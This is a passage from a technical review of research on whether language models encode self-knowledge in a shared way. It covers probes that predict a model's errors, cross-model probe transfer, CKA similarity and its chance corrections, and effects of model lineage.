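Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, asked whether a model's own activations predict its errors better than another model's activations do. They compared three large models, Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, and scored the disagreements separately. Three of the datasets tested factual recall (Mintaka, TriviaQA and HotpotQA, the last without its supporting documents), and two tested mathematics (MATH and GSM1K).

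For each target model, the researchers recorded which questions it answered correctly. They then trained linear probes to predict those outcomes from activations at the last token of the question. The self-probe used the target's own activations. The outside probes used activations from the other two models or from Qwen3-Embedding-8B, which produces vectors for text and doesn't answer questions. The researchers probed every fifth layer and averaged the AUROC over layers. They compared the self-probe with the best of the outside probes, which makes the comparison harder for the self-probe.

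Every probe was fitted to the target's labels, so the experiment measures where information about the target's errors can be found. It does not test whether a probe transfers between models unchanged.

Any two of the models agreed, meaning both were right or both were wrong, on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematical ones. Two models that were each right 60% of the time would agree on only 52% of questions if their successes were unrelated. The disagreement subset for each pair contained the questions that only one model answered correctly, which numbered between 1,588 and 2,320 in TriviaQA.

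The researchers trained the probes on all kinds of questions and used the disagreement subsets only for scoring. Within each subset, the target is right exactly when the other model is wrong. If a probe on the other model's activations were trained on these subsets, it could score well by learning to predict when that model is right and outputting the opposite, without any information about the target.

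The table gives the self-probe's AUROC minus that of the best outside probe on the factual datasets:

| Target | Questions | Mintaka | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | all | +0.017 | +0.018 | +0.021 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | all | +0.002 | 0.000 | −0.012 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | all | −0.005 | −0.010 | −0.007 |
| Gemma-2-9B | disagreements | +0.023 | +0.034 | +0.025 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | disagreements | +0.032 | +0.018 | +0.020 |
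| Qwen-2.5-7B | disagreements | +0.016 | +0.015 | +0.015 |

On all questions, only Gemma's self-probe had an advantage. Gemma's activations were also usually the best outside source for predicting the other two models' errors, so they may be more informative in general. On questions where the models disagreed, the self-probe did better in all nine factual settings, by a statistically significant margin in each. In mathematics, it had no significant advantage on either set of questions.

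Ashuach and colleagues describe the factual advantage as about 5%. This is the share of the remaining distance to a perfect score that the self-probe closes:

$$\frac{\text{self} - \text{outside}}{1 - \text{outside}}.$$

For Gemma on TriviaQA, an AUROC difference of 0.034 closes 6.8% of the distance to a perfect score of 1.0, so the outside probe must have scored about 0.50 and the self-probe about 0.53. For the other settings, the same calculation gives self-probe scores of roughly 0.74 to 0.80 on all questions, but only 0.50 to 0.57 on the disagreements. The models therefore share most of what these probes detect. A model-specific signal exists, but a linear probe trained on ordinary questions barely detects it.

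Averaging over layers understates the self-probe's advantage, which is absent in early layers and steady from about layer 10 to 15 onward. This pattern fits the middle-layer features that Ferrando and colleagues found. In a second analysis, which added the larger Qwen-3-32B as an outside source, the advantage at the best layer was 0.030 to 0.081 for the three original models. For Qwen-3-32B, the layer-averaged advantage was significant on TriviaQA and HotpotQA but absent on Mintaka.

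The self-probe may have an advantage because it detects the target's successes, or because the outside probe has learned to rely on the other model's successes and the two models' results are opposite on every disagreement. Both explanations require at least one model to have a signal of its own. But if the second is right, the size of the gap may overstate how well a model's activations identify what that model knows.

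In a further control, the researchers looked for the source of the common part by replacing each question with a sentence that only listed its names and nouns, then training probes on the target's activations for that sentence. These probes kept 54% to 75% of the original above-chance AUROC on the factual datasets and 76% on MATH, but fell to about chance on GSM1K. Familiarity with names therefore explains much of the factual signal. This result doesn't favor either account, because the new sentences would preserve both a representation of the model's own knowledge of a name and a representation of how famous the name is.

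The mathematics findings weaken what had looked like the best evidence for the hypothesis. Bakker and Louizos's transferred mathematics probes predicted whether the tested model would succeed, but *Masked by Consensus* suggests that another model's activations predict this about equally well. An important difference between the experiments is that Bakker and Louizos read the first 128 tokens of each solution, where signs specific to the tested model may have begun to appear.

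### Predicting errors from outside the model

Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Generalized Correctness Models* by training whole language models as predictors. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B to predict whether Llama would answer questions from the MMLU benchmark correctly, given only the question. Llama's predictions about itself were 69.35% accurate, and Qwen's predictions about Llama were 69.0% accurate.

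These figures are weak evidence that Llama has no special access to its own knowledge. Llama answers about 66% of MMLU questions correctly, so always predicting success would be right almost as often as either predictor was. With so little signal in both predictors, the test could easily have missed a small advantage for Llama. The test also pooled all the questions, which lets agreement between models hide such an advantage.

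When the predictors could also read Llama's response, Qwen predicted Llama's errors better than Llama did. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen's greater knowledge of the subjects, since a model that knows the answer can check Llama's response. They then trained one predictor, based on Qwen3-8B, on the past successes and failures of eight models. It beat eight predictors that were each trained on one of the models, by an average of 2.2 percentage points in accuracy and 0.041 in AUROC. Including the name of the answering model made no meaningful difference. Patterns in questions and answers evidently carry over well from one model to another.

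Mrykhin and Malykh (2026), in *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*, found much the same with a detector that uses activations. Their method adds a few trainable vectors to the input of an otherwise unchanged model and trains a linear probe with them. On TriviaQA, it raised the AUROC for detecting Qwen3-32B's own wrong answers from 0.755 to 0.868. In the cross-model tests, which used Gemma 3 12B and three sizes of Qwen3, one model read another model's answers, and the probe used the reader's activations.

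The detector built on the largest model, Qwen3-32B, was usually the best, whichever model had written the answers. Each detector also generally did best on its own model's answers. This might reflect a model-specific signal or just a familiar style, since Mrykhin and Malykh had trained each detector on answers from its own model. The detectors generalized poorly, with an AUROC between 0.52 and 0.63 when trained on two datasets and tested on a third. They may have relied on patterns particular to each dataset, though differences in answer format could also explain part of the drop.

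Both studies show that a model's errors can often be predicted without its activations. Neither tests the geometry of those activations. They bear on the hypothesis mainly by showing how high a detector can score without access to the answering model's internal state.

### Why models miss the same facts

Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, tested how well two variables predict factual recall. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, then used automated searches to check whether the references were real and accurate. For 16 models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, the quality of recall followed

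$$\text{quality} = \sigma(1.48 \log_{10} P + 0.46 \log_{10} S - 5.19),$$

where $P$ is the number of parameters in billions, $S$ is the number of scholarly works on the topic, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. With 70 billion parameters, the formula gives 0.57 for a topic with a million works and 0.25 for one with a thousand. An 8-billion-parameter model also gets 0.25 on the larger topic, but only 0.08 on the smaller one.

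Model size and topic frequency together explain 60% of the variation in recall quality, and model size alone explains 42%. Recall was better on more frequent topics in 37 of the 38 models. Larger models also recalled less-cited papers. The papers that Llama 3.1 8B recalled correctly had a median of 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the 405-billion-parameter version.

These two variables leave 40% of the variation unexplained, and models of the same size differed in quality by up to 0.23. If the variables explained everything, a larger model would know whatever a smaller one knew, plus some rarer facts, and a probe that measured how often people write about a topic would predict both models' errors. Smith and colleagues had no access to the training data, so they used the count of scholarly works as a substitute. They note that only controlled training experiments could show that frequency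 causes recall.

Shared data may not be the only reason that models find the same things hard. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) followed models from four families through training on up to a trillion tokens. They tested 91 simple tasks, such as copying a word, forming a plural or naming a country's capital, and noted when each model first reached 80% accuracy on each task. The models learned the tasks in similar orders, with a rank correlation that averaged 0.81 across 45 pairs of models and was never below 0.64.

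Amber's training data was mostly natural language, while Crystal's included much more code, yet their correlation was 0.87. Some tasks are presumably harder than others to learn from any ordinary text. But the result depends on using a fixed accuracy threshold, because the correlations fell substantially when Liu and colleagues measured each model against its own best performance. The study covered skills and very common facts, so it is less relevant to an obscure player's birthplace, which a model can learn only if the fact appears in its training data.

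### A test that question difficulty cannot pass

To separate the two accounts, a researcher could train a probe on model A, transfer it to model B, and score it on both models using only the questions that exactly one of them answered correctly. The labels must record whether each model answered correctly, so the correct-option label that Bakker and Louizos used for trivia would not work.

On these questions, B's labels are A's labels reversed. Suppose the probe's score depends only on the question. If its AUROC on A is $r$, its AUROC on B must be $1 - r$, because the same ranking is being compared with opposite labels. Therefore

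$$\frac{\mathrm{AUROC}_A + \mathrm{AUROC}_B}{2} = \frac{1}{2}.$$

This holds for any property of the question that the probe detects, including its difficulty, subject and format. For example, if A is better at science and B at history, a probe that detects science questions may score 0.7 on A but will then score 0.3 on B. The average can exceed 0.5 only if the probe uses something that differs between the two models' activations.

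The mathematics results in *Masked by Consensus* resemble this pattern. The reported shares imply that self-probes on MATH disagreements scored about 0.66 for Gemma but only about 0.4 for Llama. The match is loose, because each model had its own probe and the comparisons involved different pairs, but one would expect such results if the probes mostly detected difficulty.

Even a true shared signal might produce only a small effect. If a self-probe scores 0.57 on disagreements, a transferred probe is unlikely to do much better. When AUROC is close to 0.5 and the two outcomes are equally common, its standard error for $n$ questions is about $1/\sqrt{3n}$, which is 0.04 for 200 questions and 0.013 for 2,000. The 500 test problems that Bakker and Louizos used would yield about 200 disagreements for some pairs of models, too few to detect an effect this small reliably. The factual datasets in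 *Masked by Consensus* are large enough. The two models should also be about equally strong, because if one correctly answers every question the other does, it is right in every disagreement and AUROC is undefined.

*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) comes close to this test. It transfers a probe between Llama, Qwen and Gemma models and compares it with the receiving model's own probe, using labels based on each model's behavior. One label covers questions the model does not answer correctly, but 82% of those cases in Llama, 92% in Qwen and 68% in Gemma are abstentions rather than wrong answers. The probe therefore mainly separates questions a model will decline from questions it will answer correctly, and developers may have trained different models to decline similar questions. Scoring the probe on questions that only one of two models answers correctly would address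 part of this problem, and excluding abstentions would address the rest.

### When shared facts help to align the models

The standard reply to the shared-data view is that it explains which facts two models know, but not why they would mark those facts the same way. As in the earlier example of athletes and songs, two models could know the same facts and still mark them differently.

The reply is correct as far as it goes. However, most ways of putting two models in common coordinates compare them question by question, so the facts they share can influence the result. The effect is greatest with an unrestricted linear map. Suppose a researcher fits a matrix $M$ by least squares so that $h_A(x) \approx M h_B(x)$, then applies A's probe $w$ to B. The transferred score is

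$$w \cdot M h_B(x),$$

which is exactly the least-squares prediction of A's score, $w \cdot h_A(x)$, from B's activations. Carrying the probe across is therefore the same as training a new probe on B, with A's scores as the labels. If the two models agree on 80% of the questions, those labels are mostly right for B as well. The new probe can then find B's own knowledge signal wherever it lies, and it may even pass the disagreement test. The researcher has used no labels from B, but the overlap in what the models know has supplied an approximate version of them.

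This is a reason to be cautious about the ridge map that Sharma and colleagues fitted between Qwen and Llama. Their detector was not linear, so the identity does not apply to it exactly, but a flexible map can still pick up information in this way.

Anchors are more restrictive because the researcher fits nothing to the new model. The angles between the knowledge direction and everything else have to match, or the frozen probe will misread the new model's activations. But anchors also depend on the models knowing the same facts. Suppose models A and B both add the same knowledge direction to their activations when they know an answer and subtract it when they don't. This raises the cosine between a question and an anchor if the model knows both answers or neither, and lowers it otherwise. A probe trained on A learns which anchors A knows. If B differs from A on 60 of 300 anchors, those 60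 push the score the wrong way and cancel 60 of the other 240, which leaves the signal at 60% of its full strength. If the models differ on half the anchors, the signal cancels out, even though both models encode knowledge in the same way.

A stricter test would therefore choose anchors, or fit a rotation, on ordinary passages that don't require the model to recall anything, and then score the probe on factual questions where the models disagree. If the probe scored well, shared facts would be hard to credit for the transfer. A low score would be less informative, because the passages might vary too little along the knowledge direction to show where it lies in each model.

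### Training models on different text

Researchers can also control what each model has read. DataDecide is a set of models trained on different text collections, and PolyPythia is a set of small models that vary in their random starting weights and in the order of their training data. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, used both sets to study a different kind of transfer, in which one model picks up another's preference for an animal from seemingly unrelated number sequences. For the DataDecide models, they compared pairs with the same or different training text and the same or different starting weights:

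| Pair of models | Runs in which the student's preference exceeded every control |
|---|---|
| Same model | 86% |
| Different weights, same text | 48% |
| Same weights, different text | 37% |
| Different weights and text | 37% |

The figures concern preferences, so they aren't evidence about self-knowledge. But they show how the design can separate explanations that comparisons between Llama and Qwen can't, because those families differ in training text, starting weights and architecture. Here, transfer still occurred when both the training text and the starting weights differed.

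The same four comparisons would work for a knowledge probe. The shared-data view predicts that the probe's AUROC on ordinary questions will fall as the two models' lists of known facts diverge, and that its average AUROC on questions where the models disagree will stay at 0.5. A shared coding predicts an average above 0.5 on those questions, even for models trained on different text. The larger models in these sets would be the better choice. Tang and colleagues used DataDecide models with about a billion parameters, near the size at which Tamoyan and colleagues found a clear signal in Pythia. The PolyPythia models that Tang and colleagues used have only 160 million.

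Different collections of web text still contain many of the same facts, so an even cleaner design would add invented facts to the training text. A developer could write short biographies of 2,000 fictional people and randomly assign half to model A's training text and the other half to model B's. Neither group would be more famous or more difficult than the other, so no property of a question could predict which model knows the answer, except by chance. The developer would have to align the two models on other text, because A knows only the invented facts that B doesn't, and aligning them on questions about those facts could match "known" in one model with "unknown" in the other.

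## The view that the common geometry comes from text and architecture

The shared-data view assumes that two models represent names and topics in similar ways. This similarity might have nothing to do with knowledge. Both models learn from human text, in which questions about basketball resemble one another more than they resemble questions about chemistry. Most models are also transformers, which process text in much the same way. Either fact could lead two models to arrange the same questions similarly, and any label that correlates with this arrangement would then transfer between them. Self-knowledge probably correlates with it to some extent, because models fail more often on obscure names and difficult subjects.

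If the common geometry comes from regularities in text, it should remain when the tokenizer or architecture changes, but only trained models should have it. If it comes from the architecture, or from the measure researchers use, untrained models should have it too.

### Agreement across tokenizers

A tokenizer cuts text into pieces from a fixed vocabulary. Developers usually build the vocabulary by starting from single characters or bytes and repeatedly merging the most frequent adjacent pair until they reach a chosen size, such as 65,536 pieces. A common word ends up as one piece, while a rare name breaks into several. Developers use different text and vocabulary sizes, so one model's tokenizer might split "Barnhorst" into "Barn" and "horst", and another's into "B", "arn" and "horst". The model receives only an identification number for each piece.

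Two models with different tokenizers receive unrelated token IDs for the same question. If their geometries still agree, neither identical input nor the identifiability theorem, which requires a shared vocabulary, can explain it. But the agreement isn't evidence against an origin in text. Under any tokenizer, basketball players appear near the names of teams, and a rare name tends to break into more pieces than a common one. A probe could use the number of pieces as a rough sign that a model doesn't know a name.

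Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, compared models by their predictions, which avoids having to match either tokens or activations. After each text $i$, a model gives every possible next token $a$ a probability $p_i(a)$. The Fisher–Rao distance between two texts is

$$d_{ij} = 2 \arccos \sum_a \sqrt{p_i(a)\, p_j(a)} .$$

The distance between two texts is 0 if the model makes the same prediction after both, and $\pi$ if the two predictions have no token in common. Each model's distances use only its own vocabulary. Two models agree to the extent that their distances put the pairs of texts in the same order, from nearest to farthest.

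Picozzi tested ten models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters and four different tokenizers. Some were recurrent or state-space networks rather than transformers, meaning they process text one token at a time and keep a running summary. On 200 sentence openings, the average rank correlation between models was 0.88, compared with 0.62 for distances between middle-layer activations. When Picozzi converted each model's prediction into a prediction of the next byte of text, so that all the models were predicting the same thing, agreement across tokenizers was 0.91. Statistically removing similarities in spelling, or the predictions of a simple model based on short word sequences, left at least 98% of the original agreement, so most of it evidently comes from other regularities.

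In a further experiment, Picozzi separated the effects of text and architecture by training transformers and two kinds of recurrent network on pairs of invented languages with the same token frequencies. Changing the language reproduced more than 99% of the intended difference in geometry, while changing the architecture made almost no difference. This supports the view that the common geometry comes from text, but only for the geometry of predictions. All the networks had learned their languages accurately, and two networks that predict the same language accurately must have largely the same distances between their predictions. Accurate prediction does not guarantee similar agreement between their activations, which are what knowledge probes measure.

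The result most relevant to probes comes from Picozzi, who took 160 texts on eight topics and described each by its distances to 40 anchor texts. A linear probe trained on one model identified the topic with an accuracy of 0.724 on that model and 0.659 on others, where guessing would give 0.125. Picozzi then split each model's distances into a shared part, the average across models, and a remainder. Probe accuracy was 0.700 using the shared part alone. Using the remainder, it was 0.407 within a model but only 0.091 across models.

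Each model's remainder contained some information about topic, but probes trained on other models couldn't detect it. Transfer for topic therefore came entirely from the shared geometry, as one would expect for a property of the text that is the same for every model. But averaging across models largely removes a fact that one model knows and most others don't, so the topic results don't show whether a knowledge signal would transfer.

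### Models trained in different languages

In *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026) compared small models that had even less in common. Each had learned a single language, with its own vocabulary and training text. The researchers gave each model the same sentences in its own language and calculated CKA for all 36 pairs of the nine languages. In the last layer, CKA averaged 0.78, compared with 0.17 when they shuffled the sentences so that none was paired with its translation.

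The similarity grew with the amount of training text. It was higher for related languages, such as English and German (0.82), than for distant ones, such as Chinese and Arabic (0.64). A rotation fitted on translated sentences was enough to map one model's activations to another's. More flexible maps fitted the activations more closely but were worse at picking out the right translation.

The small models all had the same architecture, but Zhou and colleagues also found alignment among five models with about a billion parameters from different research groups. Architecture does not easily explain the effects of training text and related languages. These effects fit an origin in text and the Platonic hypothesis equally well, since texts in every language describe the same world. The choice between these two explanations matters little for self-knowledge, since neither implies that models mark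 their own knowledge in the same way.

### One model, two copies of English

Similar geometry can occur without shared knowledge. Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* by training a single model on two copies of English. They doubled the vocabulary so that each token had two IDs, then wrote half of the training text with the first set of IDs and half with the second. The two copies had the same words, grammar and tokenization, but the model had no direct indication that token 500 in one copy corresponded to token 66,036 in the other.

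The researchers then added 2,048 invented facts to the training text, such as "Cultramive is a company that sells silver-plated bicycles". They divided the facts into 16 groups. Each group appeared about 0, 20, 100 or 1,000 times in the first copy and 0, 20, 100 or 1,000 times in the second, in every combination. After training, they tested the model with multiple-choice questions in one copy and fitted

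$$\text{accuracy}_1 = \alpha + \beta_1 N_1 + \beta_2 N_2 ,$$

where $N_1$ and $N_2$ are the numbers of times the fact appeared in each copy. The ratio $\beta_2/\beta_1$ measures how much an appearance in the second copy is worth, compared with one in the copy used for the test.

The ratio was −2.6% for a model with 360 million parameters and −1.5% for one with 7 billion. Both are effectively zero, so a fact learned in one copy was of no use in the other. The ratio rose to 82.7% when the researchers forced each pair of matching tokens to share half of the numbers in their embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens at the network's input), which shows that it can detect sharing.

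The two copies nevertheless had similar geometry. In the smaller model, the embeddings of matching tokens had an average cosine similarity of 0.012, so they were almost unrelated in raw coordinates. Gaber and colleagues fitted a linear map on 80% of the tokens, and it raised the average to 0.560 for the remaining 20%. The two sets of embeddings were about as similar to each other as the embeddings of two separately trained models.

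A good linear map between Llama and Qwen is therefore poor evidence that they know the same facts. But the convergent-representation hypothesis requires only that both models mark the facts they know in the same way, even if those facts differ. Gaber and colleagues did not look for such a marking, and they measured token embeddings, whereas the clearest knowledge signals are in the middle layers.

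Their design would suit a test of the hypothesis well. One group of 128 facts appeared about 1,000 times in the first copy and never in the second, and another group did the reverse. A researcher could train a probe for "known" on questions in the first copy and run it on the same questions in the second. Because the wording would be identical, the probe could not use the text to determine which facts the model knew in which copy. Success would show that a single network uses one code for knowledge in both copies, but not that separate networks arrive at the same code, because both copies pass through the same middle layers.

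### Sixteen models on 800 problems

Usama and Chang examined both the general similarity of models and the transfer of a correctness probe. They used 16 chat models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, and 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions. Most of their figures are averages over the 91 pairs among the 14 smaller models, and come from the activation at the last token of the problem:

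| Comparison | CKA |
|---|---|
| Hard problems (0 to 4 of the 14 models correct) | 0.897 |
| Easy problems (10 to 14 correct) | 0.830 |
| Layers before the "decision" | 0.875 |
| Layers after the "decision" | 0.274 |
| Embedding layer | 0.000 |
| Middle layers | 0.944 |
| Deep layers | 0.917 |
| Trained models, overall | 0.612 |
| Untrained models, overall | 0.864 |

The models were more alike on problems that most of them failed. Their nearest neighbors also overlapped more on hard problems (0.645) than on easy ones (0.584), and a comparison that included the two largest models showed the same pattern. Usama and Chang link the pattern to attention, the mechanism by which each token draws on earlier ones, which was spread more evenly across the text on hard problems. They suggest that the models then do little more than average the input, which leaves less room for differences between them.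 This would fit the text view, since the models' encoding of the question is what remains common when they fail. But in mathematics the pattern was reversed (0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones), and in common sense the difference was only 0.007.

Splitting problems by whether each model in a pair answered correctly is more informative about self-knowledge. In the middle layers, CKA was 0.897 when both models were right, 0.959 when both were wrong and 0.935 when only one was right. So the overall geometry remained very similar even when only one model could answer. Either that difference affects only a small part of the activations or CKA is too coarse to detect it.

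Some of the similarity figures are hard to reconcile. The "decision" is the first layer at which a probe can predict the model's correctness better than chance. The overall figure of 0.612 could be an average over all layers of 0.875 before the decision and 0.274 after it, with slightly more weight on the earlier layers, although Usama and Chang don't state which layers it covers. But deep layers can't easily have a similarity of 0.917 if the layers after the decision have one of 0.274. The conflict matters because correctness has become readable in the layers after the decision, and the models are least alike there if 0.274 is right but very much alike if 0.917 is.

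The CKA score of zero for embeddings probably arises because prompts for chat models usually end with the same token. The embedding of that token would be the same for every problem, leaving no variation for CKA to compare. Usama and Chang instead attribute the zero to different vocabularies.

### The transfer and ablation results

CKA can compare models of any width, but a linear probe for a model with 2,048 numbers per activation cannot run on one with 4,096. Usama and Chang trained a correctness probe on one model and evaluated it on another's activations, across models of different widths, but they don't explain how they converted one width to the other. Without that explanation, readers can't tell how much of the transfer came from the models rather than the conversion. Bakker and Louizos found that even models of equal width usually need an alignment.

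The transferred probes predicted correctness with 66% accuracy, about three points better than the 62.9% achieved by always guessing each model's more common outcome. They beat that baseline in 78 of the 91 pairs. But question difficulty could account for all of the improvement. Usama and Chang report how many problems none of the 14 models solved, how many one model solved, and so on. Based on these counts, a predictor that knew only whether most models solved a problem, and made the same prediction for every model, would be right about 70% of the time.

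Usama and Chang also tested whether the models use the correctness signal, by removing from the activations the directions that the probe relied on. In a first test, on the only five problems that all 14 models had solved, this changed 1.5% of the models' answers. In a larger test, on problems that at least ten models had solved, it changed 5.5% of answers on average, and between 3% and 7% in each of eight models. They conclude that the signal is mostly a by-product with little influence on the answer.

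The conclusion is too strong if it extends to self-knowledge. A small disturbance is least likely to change the answer on problems that nearly every model solves. More importantly, a signal of knowledge need not affect which answer a model gives. In Ferrando and colleagues' experiments, the unknown feature determined whether the model answered at all. Counting changed answers to reasoning problems after an ablation would miss an effect on hedging or declining to answer.

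### Similarity before any training

The comparison with untrained models weakens claims of convergence more than any other result. When Usama and Chang gave the 14 networks random weights, their average CKA was 0.864, compared with 0.612 for the trained versions. Nearest-neighbor overlap was also higher before training, at 0.592 compared with 0.435 after. Usama and Chang infer that much of the similarity reported between models comes from the architecture, and that training makes models less similar.

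Untrained networks can have highly similar representations because a random network preserves some of the structure of its input. Two problems with many words in common tend to produce similar activations in any such network, and a long mathematics problem produces different activations from a short question about a misconception. The same pairs of problems can therefore have similar activations in two random networks, partly because of the architecture and partly because both networks received the same texts.

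Cárdenas Piepereit (2026), in *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, ran the same check on one pair of models, Qwen2-0.5B and Google's FLAN-T5. The inputs were single concepts instead of long problems:

| Measure (middle layers) | Trained | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.013–0.015 | 0.81–0.82 |
| Overlap of nearest neighbors | 0.18–0.30 | 0.05–0.06 |

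The two measures give opposite results. Cárdenas Piepereit attributes the low CKA after training to a few very large numbers in the activations, which dominate the score in trained models. If so, training did make the models more alike, but the CKA score didn't reflect it. This explanation doesn't directly apply to Usama and Chang's models, whose nearest neighbors also became less alike with training. The difference may come from the inputs, since single concepts share little wording or format that a random network could pick up.

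A further test supports the idea that the geometry of meaning has to be learned. Cárdenas Piepereit checked whether related concepts lie unusually close together. They did at every layer tested in trained Qwen2 and at the first and last layers in trained FLAN-T5. The effect appeared in none of the 20 tests on the untrained versions.

### Chance levels and what survives correction

A similarity score can also be high because of the way it is calculated. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, identify two causes. The first is width. CKA adds up the squared covariances between every neuron of one model and every neuron of the other. With a limited number of inputs, chance makes each of these slightly different from zero, and a wider model contributes more of them. For two unrelated sets of random activations, both of width $d$ and with equal variance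 in every direction, CKA on $n$ inputs comes out at about

$$\frac{d}{n+d} .$$

With 2,048 neurons and 201 inputs, the size of Usama and Chang's set of hard problems, the chance level is 0.91. Real activations vary mostly along a small number of directions, so their chance level is much lower. Picozzi measured an average chance level of 0.316 for the middle layers of language models on 200 texts. Nearest-neighbor scores are much less affected, because two models tested on $n$ inputs share an average of $k/(n-1)$ of their $k$ nearest neighbors by chance, whatever their width.

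The second cause is depth. Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the best match. Deeper models have more pairs to choose from, so their best match tends to be higher even if the models are unrelated.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both by shuffling. They randomly re-pair the inputs of the two models 200 times and recalculate the score each time, including the search for the best layers. They take the value $\tau$ that only 5% of the scores exceed, and rescale the original score $s$ to

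$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\!\left(\frac{s - \tau}{1 - \tau},\, 0\right).$$

Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model, similar to those Huh and colleagues used. Before correction, CKA correlated with the language model's ability at 0.86. After correction, the correlation fell to 0.45, and CKA did not rise systematically with model size. The correlation for the nearest-neighbor measure stayed near 0.85. With more capable language models, the two models' representations were more alike in which inputs were neighbors, but not in how far apart the inputs were. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis that models converge only on local neighborhoods.

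If this were also true of pairs of language models, it would undermine transferred probes. A frozen probe on anchors uses the sizes of angles, including angles to distant anchors, and local neighborhoods don't determine these. But two language models have much more in common than a language model and a vision model. When Picozzi applied the correction to language models from different families, middle-layer CKA kept 74% of its value, and agreement between predictions kept 99%. Gaber and colleagues also applied this correction before calculating their similarity scores for the two copies of English.

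Showing that the similarity between two models was learned requires comparing them with untrained models, in addition to correcting for chance. The chance correction shuffles the inputs so that they no longer match, which tests whether the two models respond to the same text in related ways. Two untrained networks can pass that test because both respond to shared words and to text length.

### Whether the knowledge signal needs training

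High CKA between untrained models makes CKA poor evidence for convergence, but it weakens the probe experiments much less. An untrained model has learned no facts, so it has no knowledge signal for a transferred probe to detect. Tamoyan and colleagues found that probe accuracy rose as Pythia 1.4B trained, which is consistent with this, but the evidence is weak because even the finished model's probe barely beat the baseline.

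This reply does not rule out that a probe on an untrained network could predict a trained model's errors, since an untrained network passes on some features of the question. Seo and colleagues' small encoder predicted Llama's errors from the questions alone. That encoder had been trained, so a random network would presumably do worse, but it would take an experiment to show how much worse.

Researchers could test this view by repeating a transfer experiment with untrained copies of the same models. The labels would still record which questions the trained models answered correctly, but the activations would come from the untrained copies. In Bakker and Louizos's mathematics test, the transferred probe scored 0.780. If the untrained copies reached 0.75 on the same problems, nearly all of the transfer would come from the wording of the problems and the architecture, whereas a score of 0.55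 would mean that most of it depended on something the models had learned.

The models might still have learned only a geometry of text. Picozzi's division into a shared part and a remainder could test this if it were applied to a knowledge label instead of a topic. If the models share a "known" direction, averaging over them keeps the content of the question and how widely the models know the answer, while each model's remainder reflects whether it knows more or less than the others. The anchors would have to be questions that all the models can answer or that none can, so that they mean the same thing in every model. A probe trained on one model's remainder should work on another's if the models share a code for knowledge. If they share only the geometry of text, the probe should do no better than guessing, which was the result for the topic probe.

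## The view that each model family arranges its knowledge signal differently

Every language model might distinguish what it knows from what it doesn't, but each model family might represent this distinction differently. On this view, a model's lineage (the weights, training text and training methods behind it) determines which parts of the network carry the signal and how the signal relates to the model's other representations. A probe trained to detect the signal in one Llama model should then work well on other Llama models and poorly on Qwen models.

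Differences in how model families arrange their knowledge signals contradict the convergent-representation hypothesis only if they remain after the families' representations are aligned. They would remain, for example, if one family used a single direction for both known athletes and known songs while another used a separate direction for each.

Some results described earlier fit this view, including the failure of transferred mathematics probes on GPT-OSS-20B and the large losses on TruthfulQA. Ashuach and colleagues also found that a model's own activations predict its factual errors slightly better than another model's activations do. But this advantage shows only that the models contain different information, which they could still arrange in the same way.

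### Inherited attention heads

Each layer of a transformer has several attention heads that work in parallel. Vicuna-7B, a chat model built on Llama 2, has 32 layers of 32 heads each. *The Truth Stays in the Family* (2026) measures how well each head distinguishes true answers from false ones when the model has a text or image to check them against. Choi, Choi and colleagues trained a separate linear probe on each head's output at the last token of the answer. The head's Truth Score is the probe's accuracy on examples left out of training.

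To compare two models, they calculated the correlation between the scores of heads in the same position:

| Models compared | Correlation of Truth Scores |
|---|---|
| Vicuna or Qwen2.5 and their multimodal descendants, same dataset | 0.77–0.98 |
| Vicuna and its descendants, different datasets | 0.51–0.64 |
| Vicuna and Mistral-7B | 0.04–0.08 |

The high correlations within a lineage are solid but unsurprising, because the descendants began as copies of the base model and further training on images barely changed their heads. The average difference in weights was about 0.03 between Vicuna and its descendants, compared with 1.01 between Vicuna and Mistral. Since the similarity is inherited, it is not evidence about whether two separate training runs arrive at the same arrangement.

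Researchers who try to detect copied models rely on derivatives inheriting internal patterns from the original. *AttnDiff* (2026) reports an average similarity (CKA) of 0.99 between a model's attention patterns and those of its fine-tuned, pruned or merged derivatives, and 0.16 for unrelated models. Lineage seems to matter less when models differ in size. Using another similarity measure, *TokenPrint* (2026) reports 0.38 for models of different sizes in one lineage and 0.22 for unrelated models.

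The low correlation between Vicuna and Mistral is also unsurprising. Nothing in training makes the fifth head of layer 12 do the same thing in both models, so Vicuna's fifth head might correspond to Mistral's twentieth, or to no single head. Comparing heads by position has the same flaw as running a probe on another model's raw activations.

Choi and colleagues used the weights of all 1,024 probes in each model to fit a single rotation that brought Vicuna's weights close to Mistral's. They then ran the rotated probes on Mistral. The rotation raised the correlation with Mistral's own Truth Scores from 0.10 to 0.31. The researchers conclude that the two families partly share the knowledge signal but express it in different coordinates.

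The result is hard to interpret because the method could bias it in either direction. Mistral's probes were trained on labelled Mistral activations, so the rotation used label information that an alignment should exclude, which could make the models look more alike than they are. But the fit still paired heads by position, which could make them look less alike. A rotation fitted on unlabelled activations would avoid both problems.

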